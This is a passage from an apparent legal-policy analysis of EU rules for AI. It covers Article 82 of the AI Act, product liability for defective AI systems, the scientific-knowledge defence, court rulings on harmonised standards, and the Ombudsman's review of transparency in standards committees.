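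A provider may still have to change a system that conforms with a standard. Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk. For example, if applicants discover a trick that nobody knew when the provider tested its tool, the authority can order a correction without accusing the provider of a breach. This makes the Act's tolerance of residual risk easier to defend, because a risk that was acceptable at the time of sale can later be judged unacceptable.

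### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Compensation follows different rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

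Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a hospital scan, the diagnostic system misses a tumour, and the patient's cancer spreads. The system is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, the court must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if a defect also contributed to the harm.

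In such a case, the court presumes that the system is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Conformity with a harmonised standard, by contrast, gives the manufacturer useful evidence but no automatic defence. The Directive does excuse a defect that results from compliance with legal requirements, but manufacturers will rarely be able to use this defence because harmonised standards are voluntary.

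A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The record of accepted risks may become the most important document in the case. It could show that the manufacturer tested for manipulated scans and had good reasons for its decision, or that it knew about a cheap safeguard and left it out. A manufacturer that recorded too little in order to avoid creating such evidence would breach the AI Act's documentation duties and have little to show the court.

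The new liability rules apply before the AI Act's security requirements do. Until then, a court may have to decide what security a patient can expect from an AI system without a binding AI Act requirement to refer to, although medical device law has its own security rules.

### The defence based on scientific knowledge

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer or its competitors knew. This test is much stricter than the "state of the art" in the draft standards, which means generally accepted good practice. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

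The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so showing that nobody could have fixed it is not enough. Researchers have published attacks that use manipulated images for more than a decade, so the maker of the diagnostic system could not claim that nobody knew about them. It would have to argue that the system was not defective, for example because no comparable product resists such attacks better and a radiologist reads every scan.

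The defence is stronger for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. If nobody outside a few laboratories could have known about them, a manufacturer that used the affected algorithms in 2025 could not have discovered them. However, the relevant period can extend beyond the sale, because it includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, for example through software updates. A manufacturer that still supplies updates when the details become public will need to replace the algorithms, and cannot rely on what people knew in 2025.

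### Victims without a claim

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or privacy violations. The honest applicant who loses an interview therefore has no claim under it, nor does a student who loses a university place after an attacker alters her file.

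They would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or national rules on negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. For many high-risk systems, the provider's own judgement and the market surveillance authority are therefore the main protection. This gives authorities another reason to look closely at the limits providers set for harm to fundamental rights.

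### When a standard becomes part of the law

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal forms part of EU law, so EU judges may interpret it even though a private organisation wrote it. The case concerned cracks in a Dublin youth centre, which the builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed on the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied for the foundations. The contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European one.

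The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding under general sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. An employer could make a similar argument if it sued the provider of a recruitment tool for breach of contract. The contract may promise more than the standard requires, and conformity would then not prove that the provider had kept its promise.

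In the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of March 2024, the court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect commercial interests, but the court ruled that citizens have an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. EN 18286, cited in October 2026, should therefore be open to anyone who asks. The cybersecurity draft is not, and DIN sells CEN-CENELEC's text from €149.80. A software company can easily afford that, but a rejected applicant or a local journalist may not want to pay it just to find out whether the draft is worth commenting on during the comment period, when their views could still change the text.

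### Who writes the standards

Nobody outside the committee can easily find out who its experts work for. The committee's online platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or clients. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent.

There are conflicting accounts of who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, claims that industry dominates the committee and that the largest technology companies are overrepresented. The European Commission points to a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence, because some consultants may have described themselves as independent, and experts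 who answer a questionnaire on diversity may not be typical of the committee. A public list of affiliations would settle the question.

The standards bodies reject the charge that they work in secret. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they point out that the working groups see each draft before it goes to an enquiry open to all stakeholders. In an annex to the Commission's reply, they add that they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

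The Commission responds that technical standards need technical experts, many of whom work in industry. It also funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards of all kinds. One of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management draft. Still, a few funded representatives cannot attend as many meetings as the staff of large companies, and outsiders cannot judge the balance of interests while participants' affiliations stay secret.

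### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with public affiliations, declared interests and published minutes.

The Commission replied that such rules would keep out any expert whose employer develops AI systems, because members of its expert groups must have no conflict of interest. This objection is sound against a ban on conflicts of interest, but not against disclosure, since an expert can name an employer and still take part. The Commission also first wanted to know how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model. These bodies earn money by selling standards, and a list of participants seems unlikely to reduce those sales. Publishing working documents could reduce sales more, because these documents may contain large parts of a standard's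 text.

The two sides also disagree about the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment. The Commission argues that the ruling creates no overriding public interest in disclosing minutes and drafts, because they are not part of EU law. In a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Teresa Anjinho rightly notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, which leaves the question open.

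Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to make the process more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

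The Commission doesn't have to follow these suggestions, but legislators now have a chance to make disclosure compulsory. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the Commission's proposal to replace the current regulation on European standardisation with a new one. The Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. They could also require committees to publish the comments they receive and their reasons for rejecting any of them, which would show whether anyone had asked for a stricter limit on the risks that providers may accept.
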